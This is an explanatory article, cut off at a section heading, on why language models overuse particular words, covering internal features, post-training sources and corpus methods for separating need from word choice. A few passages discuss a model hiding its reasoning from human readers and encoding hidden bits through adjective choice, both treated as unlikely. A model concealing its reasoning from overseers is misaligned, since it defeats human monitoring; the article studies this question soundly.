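# How to tell whether a language model's overused word reflects a learned concept or a training artefact

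## What an overused word is and what could explain it

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use some words far more often than people do. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Models also routinely use "load-bearing", a builder's term for a wall that holds up part of a house, to describe any part of a program or argument that other parts depend on. An overused word may name an idea that the model represents internally and often needs to express, or training may have made the word more frequent for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

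A model overuses a word when it uses the word at a higher rate than a stated comparison text does, usually human writing on the same subjects. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, built such a comparison from PubMed, the public database of biomedical literature. They took 10,000 abstracts from 2020, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one and write a new abstract from the summary, and compared the vocabulary of the two sets. They then kept the overused words whose frequency in published abstracts had also jumped between 2020 and 2024 with no obvious cause, such as the pandemic in the case of "omicron". Twenty-one words met both conditions, including forms of "delve" and "underscore".

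Newer models overuse other words. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite of articles by ten models and by human writers on 9,974 matched topics. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as the human writers did. Its overall mix of words was still closer to the human sample than its predecessor's, with Graphite's measure of the difference falling from 0.064 to 0.052. A model's writing can therefore become more like human writing on average while the model still overuses thousands of particular expressions. Gruber (2026) cited a count by Louis Abraham, who sorted the descriptions that programmers attach to proposed code changes on GitHub into eight groups by vocabulary alone. One group grew from 1.0% of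 the total at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Gruber reads this as a sign of how repetitive Claude is, though the growth must also reflect how many programmers now let a model write the description.

A word's frequency is roughly its semantic need multiplied by its choice rate. Semantic need is how many times per million words a text calls for a particular idea, whichever word expresses it. The choice rate is how often the writer picks this word on those occasions. If a model writes "load-bearing" ten times as often as engineers do, its text may call for the idea ten times as often, or may call for it equally often while the model's choice rate is ten times as high. The raw count is the same in both cases.

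### From internal activity to the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, one list per token, and passes them through a stack of layers. Some layers move information between positions in the text and others process the information at each position. After the last layer the model takes the list at the final position, call it h, and compares it with a stored list u(w) for every token w in its vocabulary. The comparison multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives each token a score, z(w) = u(w) · h. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

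p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Because the scores are exponentiated, a small change in a word's score can greatly change its probability. Adding 3 to the score multiplies the word's odds against every other word by about 20. Suppose "load-bearing" is a single token and training adds 3 to its score in every context. In a sentence where the word fits and had a probability of 1 in 100, its probability rises to about 17 in 100. In a sentence about breakfast, where it had a probability of 1 in 10 million, it rises to 1 in 500,000 and still almost never appears. An increase that ignores context therefore produces uses that mostly look apt, so apt use is weak evidence that the word reflects a learned concept.

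Researchers break a model's internal activity down into features to find out what it encodes. A feature is a direction or unit in that activity that responds to, or causes, something describable. Single neurons work poorly as features because most are involved in many unrelated functions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore trained a substitute network with 30 million features to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Some features tracked specific words or phrases, and others tracked sentiments or plans. The model's activity can then be described approximately as a weighted sum of feature directions plus a remainder that nobody can interpret. Each active feature can raise or lower the score of any word.

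One of their examples separates an idea from saying a word. Given the opening "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". Features for the idea of a capital promoted a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", which in turn promoted a group labelled "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "capital" features, the two "say" groups weakened but the Texas features changed little. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

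A concept feature is active when an idea is present, whichever word expresses it. A say-the-word feature mainly makes one word more likely to come next. These features suggest three possible explanations for a model's overuse of "load-bearing". The concept feature for dependence might be active more often than the idea comes up in human writing. It might be active at an ordinary rate but have acquired a stronger connection to the "say load-bearing" feature. Or the "say load-bearing" feature might become active without any input from the concept feature.

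Tracing how a model's features connect is hard. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their diagrams describe a substitute network, so they had to confirm each finding by intervening in the real one. Labels can also mislead, because a feature can be labelled with a word and active on it without helping to produce it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active on the word "green" and both raised the scores of green-related words. When asked the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect on it. The second feature fed into features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green to the code for blue.

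### Where training can add a word

A language model is first trained to predict text. It reads trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, and training adjusts its internal weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. All later training is called post-training. Most companies don't publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, along with its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. Olmo 3's base training covered about six trillion tokens. Its post-training used example answers, then preferences, then reinforcement learning.

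A model trained on instructions paired with example answers learns to reproduce the answers token by token, so a word that is common in them becomes common in its output, whoever wrote them. Olmo 3's examples include synthetic ones, which other models wrote.

In preference learning, people or other models compare answers to the same request. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A second network, the reward model, scored the language model's answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to raise those scores. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the compared pairs. In both methods, the comparisons are between whole answers and don't identify which words made one better.

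In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes every token in the successful ones a little more probable. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or working text, before the answer. If the check covers only the answer, training does not push the model to keep its chain of thought in ordinary English.

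Post-training takes much less computing than training on text prediction. *Large Language Models* gives figures for the largest InstructGPT model of 4.9 petaflop/s-days for training on example answers and 60 for the preference stage, compared with 3,640 for training its base model, GPT-3, on text prediction. Post-training can still change a model's vocabulary with less than 2% as much computing, because small changes in score strongly affect probabilities.

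The distinction between a base model and post-training is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of base training, so a habit already present in an Olmo base model need not come from human writing. Under Anthropic's *persona selection model*, post-training refines an Assistant character, roughly within the range of characters the model learned during text prediction. If that is right, some vocabulary may come with the character. Training a model to be a knowledgeable helper would make it use more of the words that such people use in the base training text, and groups of related words would become more frequent together, although no reward favoured any one of them.

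### The candidate explanations

Juzek and Ward called the problem the "puzzle of lexical overrepresentation" and listed possible causes: the original training text, the later example data, the network's architecture, algorithms such as the one that cuts text into tokens, the genre that a prompt asks for, human feedback, and other factors such as sampling settings. They thought several of these probably contribute at once, but their checks made some less likely. The 21 words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which makes the original training text a less likely cause. The base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 share an architecture, yet ChatGPT's abstracts were much more predictable to the chat version, which points towards post-training.

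An overused word might also do something for the model once it is there, which a list of places in the construction doesn't cover. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) considers this in a more extreme case, reasoning text that long reinforcement learning has pushed away from ordinary English. The essay gives six causes, which may act together, and sorts them by whether the strange language is useful to the model and whether it is part of the model's thinking. Language can be useful without being part of the thinking, just as a walk can help a person who is stuck on a problem. It can also be neither, like the red socks an athlete wears to every important match because they were on during a winning run. 1a3orn calls the division "overly neat", and it fits reasoning text better than finished prose, where a word can also be useful to the reader.

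Together, the two lists give seven explanations for why a model overuses an ordinary word such as "load-bearing". They differ in what should happen when someone removes the word, either by forbidding it while the model writes or by suppressing the internal feature that produces it.

The simplest explanation is that the model often needs to express what the word means. An assistant that reviews code all day often has to say that one part depends on another, so it would use any word for that idea more often than a general writer does. When OpenAI searched its training data for odd creature words, it found that "raccoon" and "pigeon" were tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. If need explains the overuse, a model forbidden to use the word should use synonyms about as often as it had used the word, with little loss of quality. Suppressing the concept feature should reduce quality more,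 because the model would then fail to detect that one part depends on another.

A word may also be a compact label, which the model uses often because it expresses a useful distinction in few tokens. This resembles, in ordinary English, what 1a3orn calls a "new better language", in which words take on special senses that make reasoning more efficient. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, wrote "watchers" for people who might be reading its chain of thought. Removing the words of such a language should hurt performance a great deal, and their frequencies should follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, a regular curve that holds across human languages. Removing a compact label from a finished answer should have a milder effect, making the sentence longer or vaguer.

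MattN, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that choosing among eight adjectives for a plan ("firm", "robust", "sound" and so on) can transmit three bits of information that a human reader would never notice. 1a3orn replied that the adjectives already differ in meaning (a plan can be reasonable without being robust), so a model that can use those differences has little reason to build a second code on top of them. This argument favours ordinary meanings over hidden ones, but 1a3orn left the question to experiment.

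Training may instead contain a reward that favours the word. OpenAI traced its models' overuse of "goblin" to a reward meant to encourage a playful personality. Human raters can produce a similar effect unintentionally. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) showed people pairs of abstracts, one with more model-favoured words than the other, and the raters chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. A preference that slight would be invisible in a single comparison, but training applies it across a great many. If this explanation is right, removing the word should lower the reward without changing an independent measure of quality, such as whether the code runs.

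The same reasoning applies to turns of phrase. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines models' overuse of epanorthosis, the rhetorical figure of correcting a statement to strengthen it. It names preference training as probably the decisive source and promotional web text as another. It also notes that its measurements, which compare human text with the output of fully trained assistants, cannot establish the cause.

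Model-written training data can spread a word even where no reward favours it. If one model uses a word often and developers use its output as example answers, the next model learns the word by imitation. *The One-Word Census* (2026) describes a case in which example answers made a word more common and rewards made it less common. Asked to pick a word about 200 times, the base version of Olmo 3.1 never chose "serendipity". After training on example answers, it chose "serendipity" in 14% of its replies, more often than any other word. The preference stage cut this to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. The example data included a synthetic tool for producing random words, which returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. Part of the initial rise reflects base models' general difficulty with answering questions, and the 21 occurrences suggest a source but fall well short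 of proving it. If imitation alone explains the habit, forbidding the word should not make the model's answers worse, and retraining on data without it should end the habit.

A spandrel is a habit that training reinforced because it happened to accompany success without contributing to it. 1a3orn attributes this to how reinforcement learning assigns credit. In a common method, each attempt receives one number, its score relative to the average for the same problem, and training raises or lowers the probability of every token in the attempt in proportion to that number. Over infinitely many attempts, the changes to a token that doesn't affect success would cancel out. Real training samples a limited number of attempts, so a word that appeared near good reasoning in a few successes can become more likely, and nothing systematically reverses the increase. Removing a spandrel should hurt performance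 slightly or not at all.

That prediction is hard to check. Jozdien, a researcher who commented on the essay, expects removing even meaningless tokens to lower the model's score somewhat, perhaps because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. Jozdien adds that removing the model's usual words puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which could lower its score regardless of what the words did. A small drop after removal could therefore mean that the word is a spandrel or that it is mildly useful.

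Random drift could make a model overuse a word even if the word doesn't help it succeed. 1a3orn compares this to the speech of islanders after four centuries alone, which changes without becoming better suited to the island. If drift were the complete explanation, penalising the drifted words should not reduce performance. 1a3orn believes it usually does, at least somewhat, and concludes that drift cannot be the complete explanation. Jozdien quotes one example from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which saw performance fall slightly when it rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language. However, that result concerns switching between languages, so it is weak evidence about a single English word. Another commenter, emanuelr, doubts drift because the usual algorithms penalise a model for moving far from its starting point.

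Some words may be filler that helps the model reset by pushing a failed line of reasoning out of its immediate context. 1a3orn cites a transcript in which o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote that it was going insane, and then returned to the question. Filler of this sort should come in long runs, so this explanation hardly fits a single "load-bearing" in a polished answer. Models that can call outside tools should need less filler, since a tool call also breaks the pattern. Removing the filler should hurt performance somewhat, or at least reduce the share of problems that the model solves within several tries.

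1a3orn lists two other possible causes, both of which concern reasoning text. The first is that the model might be hiding its thoughts from human readers. 1a3orn finds this unlikely, because o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do while solving dull science puzzles, but 6,943 times as often on alignment puzzles, where it had more reason to expect someone to check its reasoning. If the strange words were a disguise, forbidding them should make the reasoning plainer without hurting performance. The second is that two habits that each work well alone might interfere with each other and produce gibberish, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. Strange words would then cluster on unusual questions, and deleting them should barely change performance, because the habits would still interfere.

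### Origin and function

A favourable reward, model-written data and random drift would explain the word's origin, or why training produced the habit. Semantic need, compact labelling and resetting would explain its function, or what the word does now. Calling the word a spandrel means claiming both that it arose by accident and that it now has no function. The explanation can also change during training. 1a3orn sketches a history in which strange tokens begin as spandrels, later persist because they happen to help the model reset, and finally become part of effective reasoning.

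"Goblin" shows how a word can have an accidental origin and still express a real concept. OpenAI investigated the word's origin and found a reward that unintentionally favoured creatures. But a model might also blame "a little goblin in the timing code" for a program that crashes once in a thousand runs. The phrase describes a small hidden cause of intermittent trouble, which engineers called a gremlin long before language models existed. A feature for that concept could well be active before the word appears. If so, the reward would have strengthened the concept's connection to "goblin" at the expense of "intermittent fault". The word would then name something the model represents, but its frequency would still be a training artefact, a habit that comes from rewards, data or chance and that the word's usefulness to the task or the reader does not explain.

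The same model might also mention a goblin in advice about a pension, where nothing small, hidden or mischievous is being discussed. In that case, a say-the-word feature would be producing the word on its own. The same word can occur in both ways, so the answer may be that the concept explains a proportion of its uses. Even then, a reward could still explain the excess.

Six kinds of test can help assess these explanations. Counting with meaning held fixed compares how often models and people use the word when expressing the same idea. Checkpoint comparison gives the same prompts to the base model and to copies saved later in training. A reward audit checks whether the scores used in training favour outputs that contain the word. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as the presence of an idea, from the model's internal activity. Model diffing compares the internal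 activity of two versions of a model to find what training changed. Ablation removes a feature or a word and measures what else changes, while the related method of steering strengthens or weakens a feature as the model writes.

| Explanation | Question it answers | What removing the word should do | Tests that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent semantic need | Function | Synonyms appear at about the same rate | Counting with meaning held fixed; probes |
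| Compact label for a real idea | Function | Longer or vaguer answers; in reasoning, a large loss | Probes; ablation |
| Reward that favours the word | Origin | Reward falls, independent quality holds | Reward audit; model diffing |
| Model-written training data | Origin | No loss | Checkpoint comparison, with a search of the data |
| Spandrel | Origin and function | Little or no loss | Checkpoint comparison; ablation |
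| Random drift | Origin | No loss | Checkpoint comparison across repeated training runs |
| Filler that helps the model reset | Function | Some loss, mainly in long reasoning | Ablation |

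## Measuring whether the model needs the idea more often or only picks the word more often

Researchers usually detect overuse by counting words. To tell whether the idea is needed more often or the word is only chosen more often, they also have to count the places where the text needed the idea, including those where the writer used a different word.

### Word counts and excess vocabulary

The standard measure is occurrences per million words. *Unbalanced distributions and their consequences* (2025) finds 1,537 occurrences of "actually" per million words in a collection of recorded British conversations. Researchers then compare the model's rate with the human rate, either as a ratio or as a difference. Rare words stand out more when the comparison is a ratio, and common words when it is a difference. A word that goes from 0.1% of documents to 1% has increased tenfold, but by less than one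 percentage point. A word that goes from 50% to 60% has increased by ten percentage points, but the ratio is only 1.2.

A significance test estimates how easily chance could have produced the difference. *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (Galpin, Anderson and Juzek, 2025) applied a chi-squared test to words in PubMed abstracts from 2020 and 2024, comparing each word's observed counts with those expected if the word were equally common in both years. In collections this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant. The test also treats every occurrence as independent, although someone who uses a word once is likely to use it again. In the "actually" data, the 20 speakers who talked most produced 31% of the words, so their habits could dominate the result. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole documents or speakers instead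 of single words.

Early studies of model vocabulary in science needed either a list of suspect words or a sample of model-written text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, avoided both by adapting the method epidemiologists use to estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. They took 14.4 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to mid-2024 and calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to get each word's expected share for 2024, q, and compared it with the actual share, p.

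The ratio p/q was 28 for "delves", 10.9 for "underscores" and 10.2 for "showcasing". Among common words, "potential" had the largest gap, with p exceeding q by 4.5 percentage points. If nothing else changed how scientists write, at least 4.5% of abstracts must have passed through a model. Combining ten common words raised this minimum to 11%, and a separate set of 222 rarer words gave the same figure. Usage has since grown greatly. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) applies a related method to full papers and estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had excess model vocabulary by the end of 2025. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) uses a Lexical Alignment Score to find overused words automatically, without a hand-picked list.

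The excess ratio understates the model's overuse, because humans may still have written most of the 2024 abstracts. If a fraction f of abstracts passed through a model, the rest followed the old trend, and the excess ratio is r, the model's ratio is (r − 1 + f)/f. For "delves", this gives about 250 if f is 11% and about 90 if f is 30%. Kobak and colleagues thought 30% might be closer to the truth.

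A high excess ratio doesn't show why a word became more common. In 2017, the ratio for "zika" was 40.4, higher than that for "delves" in 2024, because an epidemic had given biomedical authors more reason to mention the virus. Kobak and colleagues sorted all 829 excess words from 2013 to 2024 by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". Almost all the excess words from the pandemic years were content words, while almost all those from 2024 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives. This division roughly separates words that writers needed more often from words they only chose more often, since no event in 2024 gave scientists a greater need for words like "delves". But style words can also express ideas. "Crucial", for example, expresses a judgement of importance, which a model may make more often than a scientist would.

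### Splitting the rate into need and choice

A word's rate can be split exactly. Let I mean that a paragraph calls for the idea and W that it contains the word. Then

P(W) = P(I) × P(W | I) + P(not I) × P(W | not I)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(I) is semantic need, measured here as a share of paragraphs, and P(W | I) is the choice rate. P(W | not I) is the stray rate, or how often the word appears where nothing called for the idea. This is bookkeeping, an application of the law of total probability. It holds for every writer and every word, so it explains nothing until someone measures the terms.

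Suppose people need an idea in 1% of paragraphs and pick a certain word for it 2% of the time. The word then appears in 2 of every 10,000 paragraphs. A model needs the idea in 2% of paragraphs and picks the word 50% of the time, so the word appears in 100 of every 10,000. With no stray uses, the model's overuse is 50-fold. Need contributes a factor of 2 and choice a factor of 25. Two other models could produce the same count for quite different reasons:

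| Writer | Need | Choice rate | Stray rate | Paragraphs with the word, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | 2% | 0 | 2 |
| Model in the example | 2% | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Model that differs only in need | 50% | 2% | 0 | 100 |
| Model that differs only in stray uses | 1% | 2% | 0.99% | 100 |

Even a low rate of stray uses matters because most paragraphs don't need the idea. If the model in the example also used the word in 0.5% of those paragraphs, it would add 49 stray uses per 10,000 paragraphs overall, which would be a third of all its uses.

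Corpus linguists, who study language through large text collections, face a similar problem. Schützler (2023), in *Frequencies in corpus linguistics*, distinguishes a form's rate per million words from its share of all the contexts where it could have occurred, which corresponds to the choice rate. *Comparing Baselines for Corpus Analysis* (2022) argues that rates per million words are often not meaningful and that researchers should count opportunities for use instead. Its example is the choice between "got arrested" and "was arrested", where the relevant total is the number of passives that could have taken either form. Researchers must read the cases to check that the alternative was plausible. As Wallis puts it, studying choice requires inferring what writers could have written instead. For "load-bearing", that means finding the sentences where an engineer wrote "everything else depends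 on this" and could have used the shorter term.

### Estimating need and choice

The most direct method is to have people, or another model, read a sample of paragraphs and mark those that express the idea. The share of paragraphs marked estimates how often the model needs the idea, and the share of marked paragraphs that contain the word estimates how often the model picks that word to express it. The labellers should see the paragraphs with the word blanked out, because a labeller who reads "load-bearing" will probably conclude that something depends on something else, and almost every use of the word will then seem to express the idea.

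This takes a lot of labelling when the idea is rare. In the example, 10,000 human paragraphs contain about 100 occasions for the idea and only two uses of the word, far too few to estimate a choice rate. *Comparing Baselines for Corpus Analysis* handles a related problem by checking different fractions of different categories and adjusting the estimated uncertainty to match. Here, a researcher could label every paragraph that contains the word and a small random sample of the rest, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

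Labelling errors also matter more when the idea is rare. Suppose labellers find every paragraph that needs the idea but wrongly mark 1% of the others. Measured need rises from 1% to about 2% for people and from 2% to about 3% for the model. The same 50-fold overuse then appears to be a factor of 1.5 for need and about 33 for choice. A small error rate shared by both writers therefore makes need look less important than it is.

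Labellers can also disagree about whether a paragraph called for the idea, and the results depend heavily on how they define it. If they define the idea behind "load-bearing" as "a part whose removal would make other parts fail", few other words fit and the choice rate will be high for everyone. If they define it as "importance", dozens of words fit, and the model's preference for one of them will look like choice. A split into need and choice therefore means little without the definition and a measure of how often labellers agreed. Using a model as the labeller would make the judgements cheaper and more uniform, but it might detect the idea too readily, particularly if it overuses the same word.

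Matched prompts reduce the need for labels by making people and models write about the same things. The Graphite comparison matched topics. Juzek and Ward matched content more closely by having ChatGPT rebuild abstracts from summaries. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) got a still closer match by having models edit human-written scientific abstracts and comparing the two versions. "Delve" was among the words that early GPT models favoured most, but GPT-5 favoured it much less. Because the edited abstract reports the same study, a difference in subject can't explain the extra uses. The model may still have added ideas, for instance by calling a result crucial when the scientist had only reported it.

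Counting a word's synonyms tests whether the word is replacing them. Galpin and colleagues started with 32 words that earlier studies had identified as overused, took synonyms for each from Merriam-Webster's thesaurus and had ChatGPT select up to five that suited academic abstracts. If writers were replacing "essential" and "key" with "crucial", those words should have become rarer as "crucial" spread. In a typical group, most or all of the words became more common between 2020 and 2024. "Crucial" rose sharply and its synonyms rose less. Galpin and colleagues conclude that the new words mostly add emphasis that the abstracts would otherwise have lacked.

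In terms of the identity, this suggests that both need and choice increased, with abstracts making more claims of importance and "crucial" expressing a larger share of them. But percentage changes for individual words aren't enough to tell how much the need grew. "Important", a synonym of "crucial", became less common over the same period, and it is so common that even a modest fall could offset large percentage rises in rarer words. Adding up the occurrences of all the listed words would give a better estimate of need, and dividing the count for "crucial" by that total would give its choice rate. The total would still miss emphasis expressed in other ways.

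Comparisons between languages provide weaker evidence of the same kind. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds that the words models overuse in several languages include adjectives for care and rigour, verbs for emphasis and nouns for importance. Either a tendency to express certain ideas or training on translated examples would produce this pattern, but a preference for the spelling or sound of an English word would not.

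### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

If a second writer rewrites each of a model's sentences without changing the meaning, the idea comes up equally often in both versions. Any drop in a word's frequency then measures how much more often the model chooses that word for the idea than the second writer does. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) ran a similar test in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, using machine translation to produce the paraphrases. They studied grammatical constructions and word pairs that readers find hard to process.

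The text came from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families, including two base models. Twelve models held a conversation on each of ten everyday topics, such as renting a home or getting a dog, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the human user. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five public code repositories and discussed their fixes with a simulated owner. All 14 wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, for a total of 980 essays to compare with 2,934 highly rated ones by American students. The human comparison texts for conversation and coding were film and television subtitles and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

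Clark and colleagues measured several features:

- word pairs that never occur in a reference collection, and how unpredictable each word is from the two before it
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- things that do what normally only a living being does, as in a conversation "eating its own tail"
- relative clauses with "that" left out, as in "the job you hate"
- stacks of three or more nouns
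- long distances between grammatically linked words.

All nine larger models used more inanimate subjects of this kind and more rare word sequences than people did. Most also used longer grammatical links, more noun stacks and more shortened relative clauses in conversation. However, for inanimate subjects and nouns used as verbs, Clark and colleagues had human figures only from the student essays, not from conversation or coding.

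To make the paraphrases, the researchers translated every model sentence into Japanese and back with the translation model NLLB-200. They chose Japanese because translating through a language unrelated to English tends to produce more varied paraphrases. For almost all the larger models, the original text had more rare word pairs and less predictable wording than the paraphrases in all three settings. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and shortened relative clauses mostly followed the same pattern. Relative clauses that kept "that" were more common in the paraphrases, which suggests that the models tended to leave out the optional word.

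The differences were smaller in essays than in conversation and coding. Each essay was a reply to a single prompt, so Clark and colleagues suspect that some habits develop over long exchanges. In the essays, translation left grammatical links about the same length or slightly longer, and it significantly changed noun stacks for only two models.

Translation changed text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model least. Within the Olmo family, the effects were larger in the instruction-following model than in the base model, and largest in the reasoning model, where they were as large as in the frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, but the uncertainty ranges were clearly separate in only eight.

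These results show that the models often had a more ordinary way to express the same content, so the need to express it can't fully explain why they used the constructions. However, translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, so an unusual word will become rarer after translation even if it was the best one available. The small changes in Llama's text show that translation doesn't alter all text equally, but Llama may have used fewer unusual forms to begin with. A researcher could put human text through the same program to check whether translation removes more of these forms from the models' writing than from people's.

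Another difficulty in applying the method to a single word is that translation can change the meaning. If "a load-bearing assumption" comes back from Japanese as "an important assumption", the paraphrase has lost the idea of dependence, so it would be a mistake to count the change as a difference in word choice. Someone would have to check a sample of the paraphrases to find out how often this happens.

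Clark and colleagues also tested whether training could change a model's choice of wording while the need for the idea stayed fixed. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, structured descriptions of events and trained it by reinforcement learning to turn each into an English sentence. The model could express each event in two ways, one usually a token shorter than the other, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". Both versions counted as correct. The reward was 1 for a correct sentence in the right format, minus a penalty λ for each token. Some runs added a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model's probabilities.

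When both penalties are present, the best possible policy multiplies the original odds of the shorter version by exp(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens saved. With β at 0.04 and one token saved, a length penalty λ of 0.01 raises the odds by about 28%, and a λ of 0.1 raises them about twelvefold. In the experiment, higher length penalties made the shorter versions more common. Without the second penalty, every run with any length penalty came to choose the shorter version almost always, whereas people vary their choice with the context.

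With neither penalty, some runs ended up always using the shorter version and others never using it, depending only on the random seed. The reward favoured neither version, so chance alone can push a model's choice rate to an extreme. This supports random drift as a possible cause of overused words, at least in a small model with nothing to hold it near its starting point.

The preference for shorter versions spread to new phrases with an optional "that", such as "sure (that)". But of the four unrelated constructions that Clark and colleagues tested, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only without the second penalty. A length penalty might favour a compact word such as "load-bearing" over a longer explanation, but the experiment gives little reason to assume so.

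### Differences between tasks

How often a writer needs an idea depends on the task, so comparing an assistant's replies with general human text will mix differences in word choice with differences in task. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, report large differences between tasks. They describe giving eight models 10,000 prompts in ten categories, each in English and Chinese, for 160,000 responses in total. They searched for more than 200 English and 150 Chinese expressions, including "delve", "That's a great question!" and "I understand your concern". They also grouped phrases with similar meanings and compared the models' phrases with 50,000 human sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit.

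Wu and colleagues define a tic as an expression that is disproportionately frequent regardless of context, but under their rules they don't check whether the context called for it. Averaged across models, the rate of tics was 0.55 in emotional support, 0.49 in role-playing, 0.13 in coding and 0.09 in translation. The rate rose by about 110% between the first and twentieth turns of a conversation. A model has more reason to express understanding to someone who is upset than to someone who wants a translation, so some of the difference between tasks must reflect a greater need for these expressions. The same may be true of the rise over a conversation.

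Each model's Verbal Tic Index is a weighted sum of the share of responses containing a tic (0.3), a score for flattery and false empathy (0.3), a repetition rate (0.2) and a measure of limited vocabulary (0.2). The weights were chosen to match human judgements of 500 responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest index, 0.590, and DeepSeek V3.2 the lowest, 0.295. In ratings by 120 people, models that flattered more seemed less natural, with a correlation of −0.87. The index is a poor measure of word choice because a flattering opening raises both the tic rate and the flattery score, and neither counts alternative words.

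The figures are also doubtful. Wu and colleagues state that they collected every response between 1 and 15 March 2026, including those from Claude Opus 4.7. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic released that model on 16 April. Unless the researchers had early access, those responses cannot have come from the model they name. They also write that Claude has the lowest flattery score, 0.312, but their table lists DeepSeek at 0.298. They have not published the raw responses, which makes the discrepancies hard to resolve.

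### A human baseline that moves

People are also adopting the models' words, which changes the human rate that researchers compare the models against. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Yakura and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes, after using a classifier to exclude scripted speech. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency had matched that word's until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The control estimates how common the word would have been without ChatGPT.

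In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its control between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. "Delve" later fell to 15% below its control in science and technology and 35% below in a sample covering all subjects. The decline began around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o free and the public came to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated.

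An experiment with 496 people shows that someone can start picking a word more often without needing the idea more often. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" or "cup". The pictures determined what participants had to describe, so they needed the idea equally often whichever word the chatbot used. In their own spoken descriptions, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot and used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

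A ratio of model use to human use can therefore change when the model hasn't. If people used a word 44% more often, a 50-fold overuse would shrink to about 35-fold. If they started avoiding it and used it 35% less often, the same model would appear to overuse it 77-fold. In written text, some of the supposedly human sample may also be model output, as with descriptions of code changes that contain "load-bearing". Using only text from before November 2022 avoids both problems, but older text contains nothing about newer subjects, such as supervising AI coding agents, and people writing about those subjects may need different ideas.

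## Comparing the model with its base model and training checkpoints

Comparing a model's word counts with those in human text can show that it overuses a word, but people and models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why. The base model is a closer comparison because the assistant started as a copy of it. If the base model writes "nuanced" about as rarely as people do and the assistant writes it often, some part of post-training added the habit.

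### Letting both models write

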